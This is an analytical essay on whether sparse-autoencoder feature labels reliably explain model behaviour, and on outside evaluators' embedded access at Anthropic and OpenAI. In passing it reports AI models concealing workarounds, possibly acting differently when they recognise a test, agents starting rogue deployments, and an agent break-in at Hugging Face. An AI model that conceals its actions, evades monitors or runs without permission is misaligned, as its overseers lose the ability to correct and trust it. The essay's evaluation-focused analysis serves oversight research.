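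With the sparse autoencoder, Opus could make up to five requests per claim. Each request covered up to 32 tokens and returned the 15 most active features on each token, so Opus could receive up to 2,400 of Neuronpedia's existing labels before it answered.

Across 1,294 claims, Opus had an AUC of 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.812 with the feature labels. The other two tools did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.819 without the labels and 0.809 with them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.746. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of requests and tokens, and had another AI improve the prompts overnight, but none of this helped. They got the same result on a second model, Qwen3-8B.

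The labels changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 13% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. This made Opus more accurate on false claims and less accurate on true ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Useful and true are different questions

The result is evidence that feature labels are less useful for explaining why a model did something, at least when a capable reader already has the transcript. This matters for system cards because their case studies usually don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues say on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that they generally can't tell how much the tools contributed without a transcript-only comparison. In the two Mythos Preview cover-ups, for example, the model's own words already suggested concealment.

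They also note that many statements about what a model believed imply a prediction about its behaviour. If a tool suggests that a model saw its workaround as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had thought the workaround was forbidden. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". This is unusually direct criticism of how Anthropic's evidence is read, since three of the four researchers work there and the fourth did the research on its fellowship programme.

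CHIVE leaves open whether the labels are true. The researchers never measured the labels' precision or recall, and they excluded steering because it would have come too close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. Even if a feature labelled "random numbers" were active on all code that generates random numbers and on nothing else, the label wouldn't help Opus predict that renaming two parameters would fix Gemma's mistake, because Opus could already see that the code was about random numbers.

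Zhong and colleagues prove a limit that makes the same point. If $A_0$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach without the tool and $A_1$ the best with it, then

$$A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer beyond what the investigator already has. If a label only repeats what is in the text, $I$ is zero and so is the gain, however accurate the label may be.

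A correct description can even lead its reader to a wrong answer. In one CHIVE case, Gemma filled in a form with "xqc", the name of a video streamer, although the user hadn't mentioned him. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, which may well have been true. But Gemma had copied the name from a default value elsewhere in the prompt, and the behaviour stopped when the researchers changed that value. Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer before it read the autoencoder's output, and switched to the wrong one afterwards.

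So a label may be true even if it predicts behaviour badly, and "flattery" showed that predicting well doesn't make a label true. Defenders of internal tools can also say that a label's main use is to suggest ideas for someone to test, as one might have done for the team with the API. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, each model had the cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases aren't many, but they suggest that a good reader can often think of the cause without the tool's suggestion.

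The better defence of the tools is that CHIVE covers only behaviour whose cause someone can find by editing a prompt. In a comment in the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the commenter, apparently co-author Samuel Marks, calls CHIVE a fair test and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he expects them to be most useful where researchers can't settle the question with prompts. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. To check this with prompts, researchers would need a scenario that lets the model do serious harm but still looks real, which is extremely hard to write.

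I find this defence plausible as far as it goes, but it doesn't help the people who would judge labels by behaviour.

If a prompt can test a label's prediction, outsiders can usually learn the same thing without the label. They need the label most in cases that no prompt will test. Karvonen and colleagues would ideally check such claims by changing either the prompt or the activations, but only Anthropic can change Claude's activations.

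## The case for checks by outsiders inside the company

Anthropic could let a few outside researchers make those changes on the company's own computers. They could run text of their choice through Claude, read the activations and steer the features, without the weights leaving the company. They would then be testing the real model with access to its activations, and neither a Gemma dictionary nor a chat window allows both. Everyone else, however, would have to rely on what these few researchers report.

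### Why inputs and outputs aren't enough

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the academic argument in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can send text to a model and read its replies, but can't look inside. That is plainly insufficient for checking feature labels, as the "flattery" example showed. A year earlier, Bucknall and Trager had written about structured access, in which a developer lets outside researchers use a model under controlled conditions without handing it over.

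Label checks suit structured access well. A tester needs to read the model's activations and steer it, but doesn't need a copy of the weights. A developer could let testers do this work on a locked-down computer in its own office.

By 2026, proposals for outside access covered the whole company as well as the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework from AVERI, an auditing organisation that launched in January under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Under the framework, which has four levels of assurance, credible audits depend on deep access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper co-written by Casper, argues that many risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which tests from outside can't reveal. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed public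 reports at least every quarter. It also argues that this arrangement should improve security, because the outsiders go to where the data is kept.

Access to staff and records would help outsiders check labels too. Someone with a staff account could look up the figures missing from the Mythos Preview system card and ask the researchers about the features and steering strengths that hadn't worked.

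That would be a check of the developer's own test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls this a confirmatory assessment and distinguishes it from one that applies independent methods. The difference matters a lot for labels. Suppose one in five of a developer's label results is wrong, and a checker catches three-quarters of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. Among the results that pass, the share still wrong is

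$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25} \approx 5.9\%$$

Now suppose that half of the errors come from the developer's software for recording activations, and that the checker uses the same software and so never catches them. The share rises to

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.25}{0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.25} \approx 13.5\%$$

The check is still worth having, but less than half as many errors get through if the checker can also test the recording software.

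### METR's pilot and its terms

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, ran the first large trial of this kind of access in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust.

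Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited chains of thought. METR also received non-public information about how the company used and monitored its AI. Neither kind of access included activations. A chain of thought can't replace them because it is more text from the model. It can suggest that a "concealment" label fits, but it can't show when the feature was active.

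The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still redact their own non-public information, and METR noted only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information.

Letting developers withdraw silently would be a serious problem for checks of labels. If 30% of developers had badly unreliable labels, and half of those withdrew after seeing the results, only 15 of every 85 published checks, or about 18%, would show unreliable labels. Readers wouldn't know that anyone had withdrawn. The four companies in METR's report evidently stayed, but readers can't rule out that a fifth withdrew.

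METR openly acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. A commenter under the summary argues that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

Such dependence hasn't stopped METR from criticising a company in public. When it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish this. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* describes the non-public evidence available from a previous review, which included five passages missing from the public version of the report under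 review, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Although this counting mistake was in a survey, a reader of a feature browser could never find a mistake of that kind.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of the academic papers. The company wants to answer to the public for its decisions but thinks some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows this information to evaluators and has them publish their conclusions.

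According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. METR is on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

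CNA's account doesn't mention activations or feature dictionaries. If Anthropic's risk assessors can query the dictionaries, METR presumably can too, but customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits. The restriction on architecture could limit access to activations, because anyone who sees an activation vector learns the model's width at that layer, which is part of its architecture.

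Anthropic could get around this by giving METR only the strength of each feature on each token. The evaluators could measure precision and recall from those strengths, and could steer a feature by its number. But they couldn't train a rival dictionary, and they would have to trust Anthropic's claim that the strengths came from the right layer of the right model.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations, each with a separate job: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training).

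Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the mechanisms that control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores for what it does. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of the four. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

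| Arrangement | Access to the model | Who sets the questions | Redaction | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Internal models, raw chains of thought | METR, in a process it refined with the companies | Each company, for its own non-public information | One report, without company approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors have, minus architecture | Not spelled out | Anthropic, within narrow limits; METR can object publicly | METR's risk assessments |
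| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints | Agreed scope of four claims | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints of one training run | METR, within that run | OpenAI, for confidential information | Findings after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, raw chains of thought | Agreed scope | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | A report on released models only |
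| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Agreed scope of monitoring, debugging and alignment | OpenAI, for confidential information | Some findings, as the work progresses |

None of the announced jobs is to test feature labels. Apollo Research's job comes closest in one respect, because Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion, and a feature would be one way to detect it. METR will have samples from checkpoints, but sampling normally means generating text, not reading activations. Only Goodfire's work clearly involves activations.

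Transluce's restriction on internal-only models would especially limit checks of feature labels. Because a feature's effects can change during post-training, an evaluator would want to test the same label on early and late versions of a model. Under terms like Transluce's, the evaluator could publish results only for the version OpenAI released. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but not to the public.

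### Goodfire looks inside

Goodfire, the startup that made its own dictionary for Llama 3 and now employs Cammarata, will analyse the internals of models at OpenAI during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, a Chinese news report, calls the work "model forensics" and says that Goodfire's researchers will look for known risks and anomalies that ordinary monitoring might miss. They will use Goodfire's own platform, which it also provides to customers for examining models and monitoring them in production.

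A team from outside OpenAI will be able to read the activations of its unreleased models, which is the access that a label check needs, but the team's purpose is different. OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes, describes the "primary audience" as OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. OpenAI's own wording is looser. The company promises "learnings and findings" as the collaboration progresses, but does not commit to publishing error rates or failures.

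Goodfire may also end up writing labels instead of checking them. If its researchers find a pattern that is active when a model cheats, they will have to name it, and somebody else will then have to test whether the name is right. OpenAI's engineers may do this in practice, because they will look for a bug that isn't there if the label is wrong. This feedback is useful to OpenAI, but outsiders will never see it.

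Goodfire worked with Ai2, a research institute that releases open models, to find out what a model had learned from data about people's preferences. Goodfire needed the data, checkpoints from the middle of training, the training recipes and the evaluations. A reader who doubts a finding about one of Ai2's models can check it against such materials, but for OpenAI's models, a reader will have only Goodfire's account, after OpenAI has removed whatever it considers confidential.

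### Narrow jobs and approved lists

The most prominent complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

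Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also accuse it of backing away from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Recently fired employees aren't neutral witnesses, but nobody needs to rely on them here, because Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Apollo Research can publish what assessors learn in conversation if OpenAI formally attests to it or if the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research can say so. thezvi agrees with the critics that this isn't what Altman pledged, but is glad that it is happening at all.

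Narrow access is less of a problem for checking labels than for checking the company. Von Arx says employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which matters most when nobody knows what to look for. Someone testing a published label already has the hypothesis and mostly needs the activations. The tester would still want to ask a researcher how many features had failed before this one succeeded, but under Apollo Research's terms the public might never learn the answer.

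The objection that OpenAI can approve the assessors' staff is harder to dismiss. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI have the final say on much of what the assessors examine. Transluce's terms allow OpenAI to screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but readers won't know whether OpenAI used them to reject anyone for being difficult.

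Checkers could also run short of time. When METR's researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Checking labels means judging thousands of passages, so evaluators in a hurry would probably delegate that too, perhaps to a model from the company they were checking.

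### Who pays

Anthropic's list of requirements for evaluators includes not holding equity in the company they evaluate. With Goodfire, the developer is reportedly the investor. IT之家 relays a report that Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying it. Goodfire reportedly thought it would be worth more as an independent company that sells to several AI developers.

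These ties could bias Goodfire in either direction. A startup that hopes to sell its tools to every developer has a reason not to embarrass any of them, but also a reason to show that its methods find real problems. thezvi remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The remark would not be a criticism if OpenAI presented Goodfire only as a contractor, but OpenAI also counts it among its independent assessors.

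Anthropic has the same problem with Accenture, the consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate its models. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

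METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment for these assessments, but they still get something of value. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give METR access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research. An evaluator that loses a company's goodwill may also lose the access its work depends on.

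### What gets past the redactions

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, one of them based on about eleven weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It had also read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated this acceleration. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

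Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to "check METR's work". He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. His argument is plausible for details about what made research faster, because competitors could copy those methods. He also said that this project was separate from the new embedded evaluations.

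Protecting trade secrets is a much less plausible reason to withhold the accuracy of labels. Suppose METR drew 100 labels at random from those Anthropic uses to monitor its models, tested each on new text and found that 80 met a standard it had set beforehand. METR could report "80 out of 100", with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%, without naming a feature or describing the architecture. That result would give a competitor almost no help in building a model.

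No outsider appears to have published such a figure for any closed model. METR's reports cover rogue agents, automated research and the pace of progress, and OpenAI's assessors have other tasks. The obstacle is probably priorities more than secrecy, since an evaluator with a few months inside a company has more urgent questions than whether a feature's label is accurate. Checking labels would become more urgent if a developer began to base a release decision on them.

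If METR did publish a figure, readers would have good reason to prefer it to Anthropic's own. METR has no model to sell, and it has already said publicly that Anthropic's evidence fell short. But readers would still have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, because they couldn't see the passages, rerun the test or try a stricter standard, as anyone can with Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-2 XL.

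A second team running the same checks could reduce the need for trust, as it does at CERN, but nobody has arranged this for labels. OpenAI has given its four assessors different jobs, and METR is the only evaluator with the highest level of access at Anthropic. If METR's judge were too lenient or its sample badly drawn, Anthropic's own staff would be best placed to notice.

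## How often labels fail when they are tested

Until METR or someone else publishes a failure rate for a closed model's labels, the best evidence on how often labels fail comes from open models. The rate matters most to people who would trust a developer provisionally, because that is sensible if 95% of untested labels are right and much less so if only half are. OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL did badly, but they described neurons, and labels for sparse autoencoder features might do better.

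### Features that miss text like their own examples

Tian and colleagues measured recall without using labels, to avoid mistaking a badly worded label for a bad feature. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. Most features scored well, and average recall was 85% to 87% in Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with a million features.

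Some features with high interpretability scores were still inactive on many of the new passages. In one of these dictionaries, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test. Of these, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Ten passages per feature is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain these results. If every feature had an 86% chance of being active on each passage, and the passages were independent, only about 10 of the 1,347 would have been active on half or fewer, and almost certainly none on a fifth or fewer.

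GPT-4.1-mini might have written poor imitations, so the researchers had people judge 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature. The judges, who included members of the team, didn't know where each passage came from. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for passages that had activated it.

Recall is probably worse for published labels, which are automated descriptions of features. In early trials, the researchers also gave the writing model a description of this kind, and its passages then activated the feature less often. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

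Features can also become inactive when someone rewords a passage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this on GPT-2 dictionaries that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each token. In their main comparison, features active on at least half of all tokens nearly always stayed active after a paraphrase, while those active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens did so only 59% to 65% of the time. A feature near the cut-off can be dropped because another feature now outscores it, even if its own score hardly changes. Some of these losses are legitimate, because a paraphrase may remove the exact wording that a feature detects.

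### The "starts with S" feature that skips "short"

Some gaps in recall have a known cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a word, because anyone can check what that letter is. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to stand for "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that word, is active there instead.

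The researchers showed that 1085 supplied the "starts with S" information for "short" in place of 6510. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the figure for 6510. But 1085 activated about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 usually does on the words that activate it, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching off 1085 hurt the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of 1085's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

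They call this feature absorption, and the training penalty explains it. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that the word "short" involves both at strength 1. Two separate features can rebuild the activation for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions can do it for

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

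with no error in either case. Other words beginning with S cost the same as before. So training favours a "short" feature that carries the first letter with it, and a "starts with S" feature that leaves out "short".

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss when one concept always implies another, and they found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active features, and the reverse in dictionaries with many.

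Absorption makes it harder to rely on sibling features to cover the gaps. An auditor could search the labels for everything to do with the letter S and still miss feature 1085, whose label would naturally be "short". Similarly, fraud always involves deception, so a fraud feature could absorb the deception direction and leave the "deception" feature inactive on fraud. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether this happens in Claude, and deception is much less clearly defined than a first letter.

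### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues tried to find out whether bad labels come from the dictionary or from the model that wrote them. In their November 2026 study, three interpretability researchers each diagnosed all 16,384 features in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. For each feature, they could see 20 passages that activated it, from weakly to strongly, and three labels written by different language models. Each researcher gave a final diagnosis by hand to between 85 and 106 features, and a classifier trained on those judgements diagnosed the rest.

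By these counts, 45% to 51% of the features had labels that fitted. Most of the others were active on passages with no coherent pattern, so better wording couldn't have fixed their labels. Only 5% to 9% of all features had a pattern that the labelling models had missed.

"About half" is a rough figure. One of the study's authors, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, spent longer on 233 of the features to provide a standard for comparison. Agreement with this standard, where 1 is perfect, was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own diagnoses and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. Among the features the experts diagnosed by hand, 47%, 47% and 58% were well explained, but the software had directed the experts towards ambiguous cases.

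Automated scores did worse than the experts in this study. When the researchers replaced the experts with simple cut-offs on the scores, 58% of the features with no coherent pattern were wrongly classed as well explained. In their sessions, the experts correctly identified 67% to 87% of these features.

One expert also found a case that looks much like absorption. A feature was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford" but not on "state", which activated a different feature. Each label looked fine until he saw the two features side by side. The experts counted only 18 to 57 features in this category, which is probably too low because they caught less than half of the cases in the comparison set and the software showed them only pairs with fairly similar directions.

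### From matching a concept to changing the output

A label can accurately describe what activates a feature and still mislead readers about what steering with that feature does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested 6,800 random features from all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens its direction would most promote if the model converted that direction straight into output. An input score measured how many of the tokens that most activated the feature were on this list. An output score measured how much increasing the feature's activation made a token on the list more likely.

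Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82, but steering with it did nothing useful, and at very high strength it made the model write "school" over and over. Another had an input score of zero and a list full of variants of "hair", and steering with it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. About 60% of the features had an output score below 0.01.

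Features in early layers typically had high input scores, and those in the last third of the layers typically had high output scores. Both scores were low in the middle layers, where Anthropic found the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. A low output score leaves a reader little basis for guessing how a middle-layer feature will affect the output, though the feature may still affect it through later layers in ways that a list of 20 tokens can't capture.

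Arad and colleagues report that after they discarded features with low output scores, steering was two to three times as effective as in results published by another team. Compared with using their own unfiltered features, it was about 1.9 times as effective at one layer and 1.2 times at another.

Researchers commonly choose features for steering by running contrasting texts through the model and picking the features whose activations differ most, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes. Anthropic also used contrasting texts to find features in Mythos Preview.

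In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen measured how well such evidence predicts the effect of an intervention. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on simple tasks such as naming capital cities. They fitted a straight line relating a feature's score on the last token of the prompt to the model's confidence in the right answer, then used the line to predict what would happen when they switched the feature off. Where switching it off had any effect, the line correctly predicted the direction of that effect in only 17% to 35% of cases.

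That looks worse than tossing a coin partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no effect as wrong, and because many of the features were active only on earlier tokens, which the line ignored. Calculating how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in its activations got the direction right in 91% to 97% of cases, but this requires access to the model's internals.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 35%. Switching off the feature that ranked first by its activations barely changed this, while switching off the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 40%. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their results, but they also explain why such cases arise. If two numbers inside a model always rise and fall together, but only the second affects the answer, the first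 will predict the answer perfectly, yet changing it alone will do nothing. Testing the model on more ordinary text won't reveal this, because the two numbers will still rise and fall together.

### How a label gets its score

When a language model judges which passages fit a label, as in Paulo and colleagues' method, the result is often a balanced accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of active passages accepted} + \text{share of inactive passages rejected})$$

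Guessing scores 0.5 on average. Many of the tests stored on Neuronpedia use 20 active passages and five inactive ones. If the judge accepts 18 of the 20 active passages and rejects four of the five inactive ones, the score is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. One more mistake on an inactive passage would lower the score to 0.75.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four kinds of score. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole passage fits the label. In fuzzing, it decides whether marked tokens within the passage fit. In simulation, it predicts the feature's strength on each token, as in OpenAI's 2023 method. Purity measures whether the feature is strongest on the passages that fit best.

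The researchers used about 250 features at a time from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure while keeping the others fixed. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}}$$

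A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. A value near 0 means the score reflects almost no stable property of the feature. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of passages | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
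| Model that writes the label | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Scores can reasonably change when the collection of text changes, since a feature for computer code will rarely activate on Wikipedia. A new random draw from the same collection should not change them much, but it was enough to make most scores unreliable. For every kind of score except fuzzing, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Reliability would also be low if all the features were about equally good, but then ranking them would be of little use.

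Average scores are much steadier than scores for single features. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found similar stability in May when he audited SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for dictionaries. He ran its automated labelling test five times on one Gemma dictionary, and the average score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Scores for single features can still be unreliable, because random errors cancel out in the average. If each feature's score had an independent error of 0.1, the average over 400 features would have an error of 0.005.

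A repeatable average could still be wrong. Chanin checked several SAEBench tests on artificial data with known features, but couldn't check the labelling test this way because the artificial features had no meaning in words. Two other tests, which remove features linked to a concept and measure the effect, did so badly that he advises against using them. At some settings, both gave a dictionary worse scores the longer it had trained.

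### High scores without reading the label

A judge could also get a high score without considering the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the token that activated the feature most strongly was in the middle. The marks on inactive passages were almost never in the middle. A rule that accepted a passage whenever its middle token was marked scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969.

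Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from what seemed to be the right version of the code. If the marks on inactive passages were instead at random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, but the counting rule would do as well as before.

The language models don't seem to have used the middle-token rule. Chen checked this on another set, the dictionary's first 50 features, which three models had scored. For each model, the rule was wrong on 11 active passages, and the model got at least nine of those right. Chen couldn't rule out that the number of marks influenced the models.

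The scores do contain some information about the labels. Chen cut new passages at random points for 49 of those 50 features and used a commercial model called Jev to predict the activations. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels between features. Jev had scored 0.478 on the stored passages, though these were also shorter. The order of the features stayed fairly similar, so the flaw in the test hasn't been shown to make bad features look better than good ones, but it does make the size of a score hard to interpret.

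### What this means for labels on closed models

If Anthropic published a detection score of 0.90 for a label on Claude, readers would need to know how it had drawn the passages, which model had judged them, and what a rule that ignored the label would have scored. They'd also need to know whether Anthropic had chosen the feature because of its score. If so, the expected score on a new draw would be roughly

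$$\text{average} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{score} - \text{average})$$

The Pythia detection scores average about 0.67 and have a reliability of 0.18, so a feature that scored 0.90 would be expected to score only about 0.71 the next time. Anthropic's tests may be far more reliable, but readers can't tell from a published score alone.

Choosing features by hand should work better, because researchers can read the passages, try rival labels and steer the model, as they did with the code-error feature. How much better depends on how many wrong labels pass the developer's checks. Suppose half of all labels are wrong and the checks never reject a right one. If a fifth of the wrong labels pass, 83% of the published labels will be right. If half of them pass, 67% will be. Readers of a system card can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, because they don't see the labels the developer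 rejected.

If a label has been tested only with an automated score, even odds that it describes the feature well seem a reasonable starting point. The odds should be better for the claim that strong activations fit the label, and worse for claims about recall or steering. These odds justify some provisional trust, but not enough to treat an inactive "deception" feature as reassuring.

### Larger dictionaries and stronger labelling models

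A developer could object that these studies used cheap labelling models and smaller dictionaries than its own. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, about 2,000 times as many as the one Kim and colleagues studied. Larger dictionaries cover rarer concepts, as Anthropic found with chemical elements and cities.

The evidence suggests that larger dictionaries have lower recall. Tian and colleagues found that features in Gemma dictionaries of 65,000 features were active on an average of 92% to 94% of similar passages, compared with 85% to 87% for dictionaries of a million. Recall also fell with size among smaller dictionaries of seven different designs.

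Huang, Jiang and colleagues varied dictionary size separately from the number of features that could be active at once. Size alone made almost no difference to how often their rarer features survived a paraphrase, but raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered survival from 65% to 50%. Tian's team, however, found that dictionaries with more active features had better recall. The two teams used different kinds of dictionary and different tests, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement. Neither team found that a larger dictionary helps, and neither tested one with more than about a million features.

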